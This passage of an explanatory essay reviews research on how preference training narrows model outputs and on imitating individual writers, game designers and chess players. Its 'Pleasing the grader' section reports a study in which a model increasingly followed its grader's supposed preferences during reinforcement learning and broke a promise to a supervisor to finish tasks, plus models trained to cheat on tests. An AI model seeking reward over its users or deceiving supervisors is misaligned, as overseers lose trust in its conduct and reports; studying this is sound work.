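When the starting odds are equal, a $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the raters' split. A $\beta$ of 0.1 almost eliminates the minority's choice, even though no rater changed their mind and the reward model fitted the data perfectly. In the third column, $\beta$ acts on the raters' split as temperature acts on a model's probabilities. The last column is probably closer to practice, because a pretrained model has usually learned some of the majority's preference, and training then adds that preference again.

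Theorists disagree about which part of the target to blame. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes a bias to the KL penalty, calls the extreme case "preference collapse", and proposes a different penalty meant to match the raters' split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the aim of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only holding the collapse back. Its remedy divides each reward by the output's current probability, which makes the trained model produce outputs in proportion to their rewards, so two outputs with rewards of 60 and 40 would appear in a 60:40 ratio. On either account, a developer could train a model to keep the split.

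*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also points out that, under the usual target, any output the original model could produce keeps some probability, so the collapse is never total. Still, an option that falls from 40% to 2% will seem to most users to have disappeared.

A pooled reward can also override what the model has inferred about a particular person. In the earlier example, two telltale passages identified critic X well enough for the pretrained model to give rejection a probability of 78%. If pooled raters prefer acceptance by 60 to 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training divides the odds of rejection by 57.7, and its probability falls to about 6%. For the trained model to reach even odds, the context would have to raise the pretrained model's probability of rejection to 98%.

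This calculation assumes that the reward gap is the same whoever the prompt names. The gap could vary, because a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If a prompt asks for X's verdict, raters who know X's work well enough to recognise a good imitation could reward the rejection. Raters might know a famous critic's work that well, but not the work of the editor with the filing cabinet.

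### Raters' liking for familiar text

The 60:40 example concerns people who disagree. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second way of losing variety, which would operate even if all raters had the same taste. It attributes this loss to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. When two answers are equally good, raters therefore choose the more conventional one. Psychologists had found similar effects for many other things, including a tendency for people to like what they have met before.

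They tested this on ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured each answer's probability under two pretrained models. Raters tended to score the more probable answer as more helpful. The fitted weight on typicality, $\alpha$, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

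Adding this bias to the reward gives

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

Among answers of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1, $\gamma$ would be 2 and a 60:40 split would become 69:31. The measured 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, since a more predictable answer may be clearer, and raters would be right to reward that. So the experiment is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the whole preference is a bias.

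Zhang and colleagues give an example of the resulting sameness. They asked a model three times for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", and all three stories opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold.

They also measured how much variety each stage of training removed, using poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and a score that rises as the poems grow less alike in meaning. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on people's and models' preferences, which is 23.8% of the original. About 70% of the loss therefore happened before the developers used any preferences. Typicality bias in ratings can't explain that part, although the people or models who write example answers may well have conventional habits too.

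Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the variety without retraining by asking for five poems, each with its probability, instead of one. With this method, which they call verbalized sampling, the fully preference-trained model kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity. Across several models from 2025, the method raised the diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

The added variety may not come from asking for probabilities. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale, single requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. For poems and stories, however, the plain list helped much less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers to a question, or somewhat worse. In either case, the variety was still in the weights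 and a different request brought it out, which supports Lambert's elicitation view.

### Writing and judging can come apart

If training on preferences makes a model write predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing, which would matter to anyone hoping to use it in place of an editor. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

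The models' stories became more predictable with training. When scored by a pretrained model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Almost all of this drop came with fine-tuning on example answers, as did most of the loss with Tülu's poems.

The trained models hardly changed as judges. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no model's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its pretrained version's. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten prompts, but Nik Khah and Bahreini put an upper limit of about five points on the increase, even for pairs that differed greatly in predictability.

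The wording of the question mattered far more. One Zephyr judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the intact story 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better". The other trained judges also failed the scrambled-text test for "creative" and passed it for "better".

Both families are very small by current standards. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so it is hard to distinguish a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories by later models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build cleaner pairs from a single model, but the less predictable stories kept coming out incoherent. For example, one described a river on a map and, a paragraph later, explained why the map didn't show it.

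Even so, the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model of an editor's judgement. A chatbot's bland prose is poor evidence that its verdicts are equally bland. If its verdicts are in fact less bland, having a model write many drafts and then choose among them as the editor would may work better than asking it for one draft in her style.

### Restoring variety doesn't restore the person

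Skobelev and colleagues asked whether more training could restore the lost variety. They measured variety by collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60:40 on a question, their collision is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a model that splits 98:2 has a collision of 0.96. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a ratio of 1.85, where 1 would mean that the model varies as much as people do.

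They gave four small chat models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of a demographic group, and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents from that group. Three models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth model's was close to 1. Then they fine-tuned all four on real people's answers. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

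With only a few examples, though, the model that had started close to 1 got worse on all three surveys, reaching 2.22 on one, before it recovered. Models can also vary too much. When the same four wrote computer programs, two of them started out producing more varied programs than human programmers did, and fine-tuning reduced their variation towards the human level.

A theorem in the same paper explains why enough fine-tuning works. The gap between the model's collision probability and people's can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss (its loss above the lowest achievable), so an excess of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. This kind of fine-tuning rewards a model for matching people's answers rather than for scoring well with people, so as the model gets better at the task, the variety of its answers has to approach the variety of theirs.

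However, matching the variety in a group's judgements can make a model worse at predicting individual members. If 60 of 100 editors always cut the anecdote and 40 always keep it, a model that answers at random in those proportions agrees with a randomly chosen editor 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A collapsed model that always cuts agrees 60% of the time. Repairing the collapse therefore reproduces the profession's split but lowers the model's agreement with individual editors, on average. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about which editor it is predicting.

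Variety helps indirectly, because an editor who keeps anecdotes can't choose a draft that keeps one if the model never writes such a draft. But she still has to choose, and somebody or something has to record her choice before a model can learn from it.

### Pleasing the grader

Besides ending up where the reward pushes it, a capable model could learn something more general, that a grader exists and that it can score higher by working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this at several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

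A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its user's whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts about what different parties prefer, and fine-tuned copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones, and another learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the quotation marks. If the first copy uses single marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader.

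They repeated this for two other matters of coding style, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of the users. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more often later in the run than earlier, whichever party the grader conflicted with. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

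The difference was larger in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A late-stage copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were swapped. An early-stage copy broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

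All of these results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, with an automatic grader. But measurements on separate models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests showed an effect in the same direction. In one of those models, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training.

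### When the grader is one person

Suppose the magazine editor does all the rating herself. If she prefers cutting to keeping nine times in ten, the fitted gap is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the trained model would practically always cut. The sharpening that erased the preference of four raters in ten when ratings were pooled now works in her favour, because it removes only her lapses. Evidence discussed later, on reward models fitted to one user, bears on how well this works with real people.

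Siding with the grader could do harm even though she would be both grader and user, because approving an edit is different from making it. She might see that the model has cut the anecdote, think the result is fine, and click the thumbs-up, even though she would have moved the anecdote to the end herself. Thousands of such clicks would train the model on what she accepts. If the pattern in o3 carries over to human graders, which that study did not test, more training would make the model more responsive to whatever earns her click, including things she would be embarrassed to learn had swayed her.

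Typicality bias could also remain after the change. She may have clear views on anecdotes and still prefer the smoother of two paragraphs on a quick reading. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias across many raters, not within one expert, so its size in someone like her is unknown.

On a more optimistic reading, a model that accurately represents what she would reward also, for most purposes, accurately represents her taste. What she would reward differs from her taste where her ratings are careless or where she can't see what the model did. The two may also differ when she stops rating. Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing makes a grader-pleasing model act as its developers intended when no grader is present.

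The developer could avoid much of this by using decisions in the expert's archive that she made before any model was involved. The developer could hide each decision, have the model predict it, and reward a match. A flattering note or a smooth paragraph would not increase the reward. Her old decisions contain lapses too, but those lapses are her own rather than reactions to a model's suggestions.

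### Answers that a machine can check

Training can reward a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward does not depend on anyone's taste, so it does not favour the majority's. In Lambert's account, developers fall back on preferences when there is no right answer to check.

The vote at temperature zero helps only when people make different mistakes, but a checked reward can raise the probability of an answer that hardly anyone would give. If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.05, its odds are multiplied by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and it ends with a probability of 99.8%. In practice, training can reward only what the model produces, and at one in a million, the model would need about a million attempts to produce the right answer once.

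Mathematical results from 2026 show how far work of this kind can go. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The three manuscripts withdrawn the next day had a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

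No mathematician had solved these problems, so the model can't have copied a solution from one. It had learned from mathematicians' writing, though, and the results don't separate what reinforcement learning contributed from what pretraining did. They do show that a model trained on everybody's work isn't bound to produce work of only average standard. Whether a model can learn one person's taste is a separate question, which these results don't address. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, ugly or beautiful, so its verdicts wouldn't teach a model which of two valid proofs Erdős would have preferred.

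In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if checked rewards can push a model past its sources while pooled ratings push it towards whatever raters agree on. Models can still improve at open-ended work, as they did quickly in Anthropic's test of researchers' detours.

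A program can check whether the editor cut the anecdote, because her decision is on record. Whether she was right to cut it is an open-ended question on which distinguished editors could disagree. When someone has left a record of decisions, that person's particular taste can therefore be easier to reward than excellence, even though mathematics has made excellence look easy to reward.

Pooling therefore comes from the choice of reward. The formula for the trained model includes a reward $r$, but a crowd doesn't have to supply it. A developer can use the combined picks of thousands of raters, or citations and journal decisions, which pool the judgements of a more expert crowd. The developer can equally use a proof checker's verdicts or one editor's archive. The second link of the pooling argument accurately describes companies' usual practice, but reinforcement learning doesn't require it.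 One person does provide less data, because an editor's archive contains only the decisions she had time to make, while a proof checker can score millions of new attempts.

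## Controlled experiments: imitating an author and pleasing readers

To imitate one writer instead of a crowd, a developer can fine-tune a model on that writer's books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with 30 living authors. Readers trained in creative writing firmly rejected models' imitations when the models worked from a prompt alone, but after fine-tuning, the same readers preferred the model's imitations to those of skilled human writers. This is strong evidence that a general model can take on much of an individual's style, but much weaker evidence about judgement, because the experiment's design fixed most of the author's choices in advance.

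### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues worked with five doctoral students of English literature to pick 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 for each imitation of up to 450 words. The writers chose whom to imitate and took as long as they liked. Three writers imitated each author.

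Every writer worked from a brief containing 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as a prompt.

For the 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained each copy to produce the original passage from the summary and the author's name. The training set left out the passage that the human writers were imitating.

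Readers saw two unlabelled excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine. To judge quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and picked the excerpt closer to it. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online served as general readers. Together, the two groups made 10,920 choices.

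The results come as odds ratios. Suppose readers pick the AI excerpt 74% of the time. Its odds of selection are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 8. When readers choose between two excerpts and pick the AI one with probability $p$,

$$\text{OR}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8 therefore means that readers picked the AI excerpt almost three times as often as the human one, rather than eight times as often. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and a ratio below 1 favours the humans. The percentages below come from the formula, and for the fine-tuned models they match the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues give.

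| Readers | Question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained readers' judgement of quality after fine-tuning is the least certain of the reversals. Its 95% interval is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt between 52% and 63% of the time.

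The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. The lead was statistically clear for 26 authors on style and 21 on quality. These counts need some care because each model contributed only one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones. General readers made seven in eight of the judgements, so the result for Atwood, for example, mostly reflects what they thought of one passage.

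The researchers found almost no link between how much text they had by an author and readers' preference for the imitations, even though they had only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. They trained only once on the text of four authors with long or numerous books and three times on everyone else's, which narrows the difference in training somewhat. The result suggests that two books can be enough, but it leaves open how a model would do with a few dozen pages.

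The median cost per author was $81 (range $25 to $276), including generating 100,000 words of raw text. At the study's rates, a human writer would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison leaves out the considerable work it would take to turn raw passages into a novel.

### What the models beat

The human texts in this experiment were imitations by other writers. The 74% figure therefore means that trained readers usually found the model's text closer to Atwood's writing than a talented writer's imitation was. It doesn't show that the model writes as well as Atwood, or that readers would mistake its work for hers.

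The experiment left out the author's own passage because readers might have recognised it or found it online, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* That was sensible, but it leaves the experiment without a ceiling. If readers had compared the model's excerpt with an unfamiliar passage by the same author, their preference would have shown how much of the author's style was still missing. Test-retest consistency provides a similar ceiling for a person's answers.

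A second useful comparison would be a model fine-tuned on one author and asked to imitate another, because some of the gain may come from sounding less like a chatbot, which training on almost any good novelist could achieve. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detection score. Cliché density accounted for 16% of that effect, and for practically none of it afterwards. Readers asked which excerpt is closer to Ishiguro will tend to reject one full of clichés, even if nothing about the other particularly resembles his writing. Still, trained readers favoured the fine-tuned models more strongly on style than on quality, so the models had probably learned something about each author as well.

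The brief also fixed the content. For one excerpt, from the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, the summary specified that the narrator buys a television and video recorder to tape the September 11 attacks, watches the footage repeatedly, and sees a woman who resembles her friend Reva leap from the North Tower. Moshfegh had already decided these events, and that the narrator would find the fall beautiful, leaving the imitators to supply the sentences, rhythm and imagery.

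Those are real choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon reasonably argue that composing literary prose to a fixed summary takes more than parody. But a summary that included the magazine editor's three-paragraph anecdote would have required every imitator, human or machine, to write it. The experiment tests style and short composition, so it can't show whether a model would have ended the novel there or thought of the video recorder.

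The researchers may have helped the models a little by using GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward or inconsistent passages in the fine-tuned output, and by generating a new excerpt when one omitted part of the summary. GPT-4o's pretraining data may also have included these famous books, so the model could have been trained on a passage even if it was left out of the fine-tuning set. The researchers did check the excerpts for copied wording and replaced the few that contained any.

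### Trained and general readers

When the models worked from prompts, trained readers chose the AI excerpt as better written 27% of the time, while general readers, judging much the same set of texts, chose it 57% of the time.

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, general readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Trained readers gave longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and wrote about the narrator's point of view, particular images, and passages that explained too much.

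A model rewarded for pleasing those general readers would learn to shorten Wallace's sentences. Here the second link of the pooling argument affects fidelity to an author as well as quality. The general public is also the larger market. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

Trained readers would be better raters for a literary magazine, but their tastes also differ. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored between 0.41 and 0.67, while general readers scored between 0.08 and 0.26. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figures to diverse tastes. Careless answers would also lower agreement, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or had a chatbot write their explanations. Asking the same readers twice, as Leder and colleagues did, would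 have distinguished diverse tastes from careless answers.

Trained readers can also favour writing because it is easy to read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them which of their preferred excerpts came from a model. One worried about having judged mainly by readability and chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique." That would fit the typicality bias found in raters of chatbot answers. It also makes the 58% result on quality harder to interpret, since some trained readers later doubted the standard they had used.

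### Ordinary writers and a few samples

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can imitate 400 everyday people who wrote news articles, work emails, blogs or Reddit posts. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for that text in the person's style. They did not fine-tune the models or use human judges.

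One measure was authorship attribution. The researchers trained programs to recognise the authors in each genre and counted how often the right person appeared among the five most likely. They also ran the test with only the summary and no writing samples, which makes a good population baseline. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4o. The last column shows the individual gain as a share of the gap between that baseline and the score for the author's real texts.

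| Genre | Summary only | With five samples | Author's real texts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 25% |
| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% | 61% |
| Blogs | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% | 28% |
| Reddit posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models do fairly well with news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. In the news baseline, however, GPT-4o reached 84% without seeing any of the journalist's writing, probably because each journalist covers different subjects and the summary reveals the subject. Adding samples of the journalist's writing raised the score by less than three points. The real success was in email, where samples more than doubled the score.

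A second measure used a program to test whether the generated text and the real one had the same author. With samples, GPT-4o passed 95% of the time for news, 96% for email, 64% for Reddit and 19% for blogs. Here too, it reached 93% for news with the summary alone. A third measure compared word use and grammar with each author's habits. Samples brought the models' text closer to those habits, but the author's own texts were closer still.

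The fourth was an AI detector, GPTZero. Even with samples, GPT-4o passed as human in fewer than 1% of its news articles, blogs and Reddit posts, and in 17% of its emails. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, passing in 54% of emails and around 20% of the other types. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at detecting text from OpenAI's models, so these figures are a poor guide to which model imitates best.

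Scores stayed roughly level as the number of samples rose from two to ten. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), a separate test of imitation from prompts, performance peaked at five excerpts, although the researchers tried up to 20. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For emails, it cut attribution from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models, perhaps because a narrow set of samples shows less of how the person writes.

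This plateau is a little surprising, since an ideal predictor becomes more certain about the author as it reads more. Five samples may be enough for a chatbot to recognise how somebody writes, but not to overcome the style its later training favours. This explanation would also fit the large effect of fine-tuning, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models that were available in January 2026. They gave each model three product reviews by one Amazon customer and asked it to write that customer's review of a different kind of product. They did this for 100 customers, chosen because their reviews were unusually consistent in style. A program then measured the stylistic distance between the new review and the real ones. On average,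 two reviews are 0.20 apart if the same person wrote them and 0.37 apart if different people did. They counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.265.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Claude's imitations were an average distance of 0.38 from the customer's reviews, about as far as a stranger's reviews would be.

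Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, or between three and four per review. With a prompt that prohibited copying, they still contained 690. The customers also repeat themselves, but two sets of their own reviews had only 58 sentences in common. Most of the other models reused the customers' favourite phrases less than the customers did.

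Consistent writers were easier to imitate, and this pattern was clear for five of the six models. Distinctive writers were neither easier nor harder. An editor who always strikes out semicolons would therefore be easier to copy than one whose style changes with every article, even if each article were unremarkable.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because their results on prompting are similar. Trained readers rejected prompted imitations of Nobel laureates, and programs mostly rejected prompted imitations of bloggers and Amazon customers. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but none of the fine-tuned ones. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it flagged over 99% of GPT-4o's blogs and Reddit posts.

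The difference in method is therefore the best-supported explanation. When Chakrabarty and colleagues switched from prompting to fine-tuning, the model's results against human writers improved on style for 29 of the same 30 authors, by a median of 34 percentage points. But fine-tuning also used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of using the author's complete works. Given the plateau at five excerpts, though, a somewhat longer prompt probably wouldn't have been enough.

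The choice of authors could also matter. Prompting failed even with famous authors, but fame might make fine-tuning easier, because GPT-4o probably knew Atwood's work already. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out because most users supply only a few samples and a separate model for each user is expensive. But the bloggers in their data had written about 500 posts each on average, so fine-tuning on those posts would be a good test of whether the method works for unknown writers.

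The measures also set different standards. Readers chose the closer of two imitations, while the attribution programs tested whether an imitation could pass for the author's own work. A model's imitation can win the readers' comparison and still fail the programs' test, and so could one by a gifted creative writing student. Nobody ran the human imitations through the programs, so it is unclear how hard their test is to pass.

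The age of the models seems to be the weakest explanation for these results. Both studies from 2025 used GPT-4o, and the newer models that Gupta and Ishihara tested still failed when prompted. Stronger models have come out since January 2026, so prompting may work better now than these results suggest. The evidence that fine-tuning works comes only from GPT-4o, now an old model, and a newer one could well do better.

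### Selling to a crowd

Readers in a study lose nothing by choosing badly. But in *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people spend their own earnings in a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, trying out the game between rounds. They then acted as buyers of games designed by others. For the AI-designed games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one paragraph of ideas for making a plain game more creative and fun, and the same coding agent carried them out. Claude couldn't test or revise the result. In the second study, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals designed games. In the third, 549 new buyers chose among games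 from the first two studies. Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, registered only the first study in advance and added each of the others shortly before recruiting for it, so the comparison with professionals was planned before its results came in.

Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game instead of the plain version it came from. The computer then drew a random price, and they paid that price only if it was below their limit, so nobody could gain by overstating or understating their limit.

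On average, buyers in the first study would pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The professionals did better than the amateurs but trailed the AI by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers in the third study also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents without the label and 6.0 cents with it.

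The designers hadn't expected this. Amateurs predicted that their own game would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals predicted 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

In this market, the same coding agent produced games that people liked more when another model gave the instructions than when a human did. These results are strong evidence against the view that a machine can do the work but a person must supply the taste. However, the humans had only minutes, and Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far their findings extend to books or music, where a few stars earn most of the money.

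They also looked for exceptional human work and found none. The AI was ahead at every tenth of the price range except the lowest, although not always by a statistically clear margin. But almost every game in the first study had exactly one buyer, and those in the third had fewer than two on average. With so few buyers per game, it is hard to tell whether a price of 95 cents reflects a superb game or a generous buyer. The experiment is therefore good evidence about typical games but weaker evidence about the best ones.

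An average price also doesn't show how buyers' tastes differ. Suppose one buyer in ten would pay a dollar for a strange game and the other nine would pay 30 cents each. The average is 37 cents, so the strange game ranks below one for which everybody would pay 47 cents, even though the first buyer values it more than twice as much. The results would look the same whether human designers had made many games like the strange one or none. To find out, the experiment would need many people to price the same games, preferably twice.

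The AI was also never asked to design the game that a particular participant would have designed. It received the same request every time, and its success shows that it can please buyers without knowing anything about the designer. The designers valued their own games in ways that the buyers' prices don't measure. About 72% were willing to pay for a personal link to their game, and 81% were at least moderately proud of it. Those who had watched the AI at work later made games that buyers rated as more creative and more polished, but these designers took slightly less pride in their games. They may have been less proud only because they had learned that a machine could do the job, but they may also have begun to make what buyers like instead of what they would have chosen themselves.

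## Game records: predicting the moves of individual chess players

Unlike the reading experiments, chess records contain a person's decisions with hardly any writing style, so a model can imitate a player only by choosing the moves that the player would choose.

An active player on Lichess may have a record of tens of thousands of games, with about 40 decisions in each. The rules fix the options in every position. An engine such as Stockfish can estimate how good a move was regardless of who played it, so researchers can separate a player's skill from the player's peculiarities. A model of an individual player succeeds only when it makes the same move as the player, even if the move is a blunder, whereas the chess models described earlier succeeded by outplaying the people in their training games.

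### The rating-level baseline

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves instead of looking for the best ones. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one band of ratings, from the 1100s up to the 1900s. (A rating measures strength, and a player who is 200 points ahead should win about 75% of the time.)

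They tested every network on 10,000 new games from each band. They skipped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left. Versions of Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing against itself, reached 46% at most. Maia's networks each reached between 51% and 53% on the band they predicted best.

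Each Maia network was most accurate for players near its own rating band. For players rated above the training range, accuracy fell and the gap between Maia and the strongest engines narrowed. The networks for the 1100s and the 1900s still predicted the same move in 65% of positions. Much of what Maia predicts is therefore common to weak and fairly strong players, so less of it can be specific to one person.

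### A separate model for each player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took the Maia network for players rated in the 1900s and fine-tuned a separate copy on the games of each of 400 amateurs with at least 20,000 games. On average, the copies predicted their own players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best rating-level network did. The researchers had expected this to fail, because it wasn't clear that individuals differ enough for a personal model to beat one trained on many people.

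The gain depended heavily on how much each person had played. The table includes some less active players, whom the researchers added to test this.

| Games played (at least) | Rating-level Maia | Personalised Maia | Individual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
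| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, personalising made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned chance patterns in a small sample. The totals overstate the amount of training data, since the median player in the 5,000-game group supplied only about 2,400 training games.

The personalised networks kept their lead throughout the game. Familiar openings don't explain this, because by the fifteenth move on each side only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training games. Both kinds of network predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but the personalised networks were more accurate at every level of move quality, from the best moves to serious blunders. Fine-tuning picked up some of the players' characteristic blunders, which are personal but have no merit.

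Positions after the opening hardly ever recur, so it is harder to tell how close these models come to a player's own consistency, meaning how often the player would repeat the same move in the same position. For the 20,000 group, the 4-point gain closes about a third of the gap between baseline and consistency if the players would repeat 65% of their moves, but about a tenth if they would repeat 90%.

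### Learning a player from twenty games

Few people have played enough games for this method. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their system, Maia4All, can adapt to a new player from 20 games.

Maia4All builds on Maia-2, a single network that covers every level of strength. Maia-2 receives the position and an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that represents one of 11 rating groups. Maia4All instead gives each player their own embedding.

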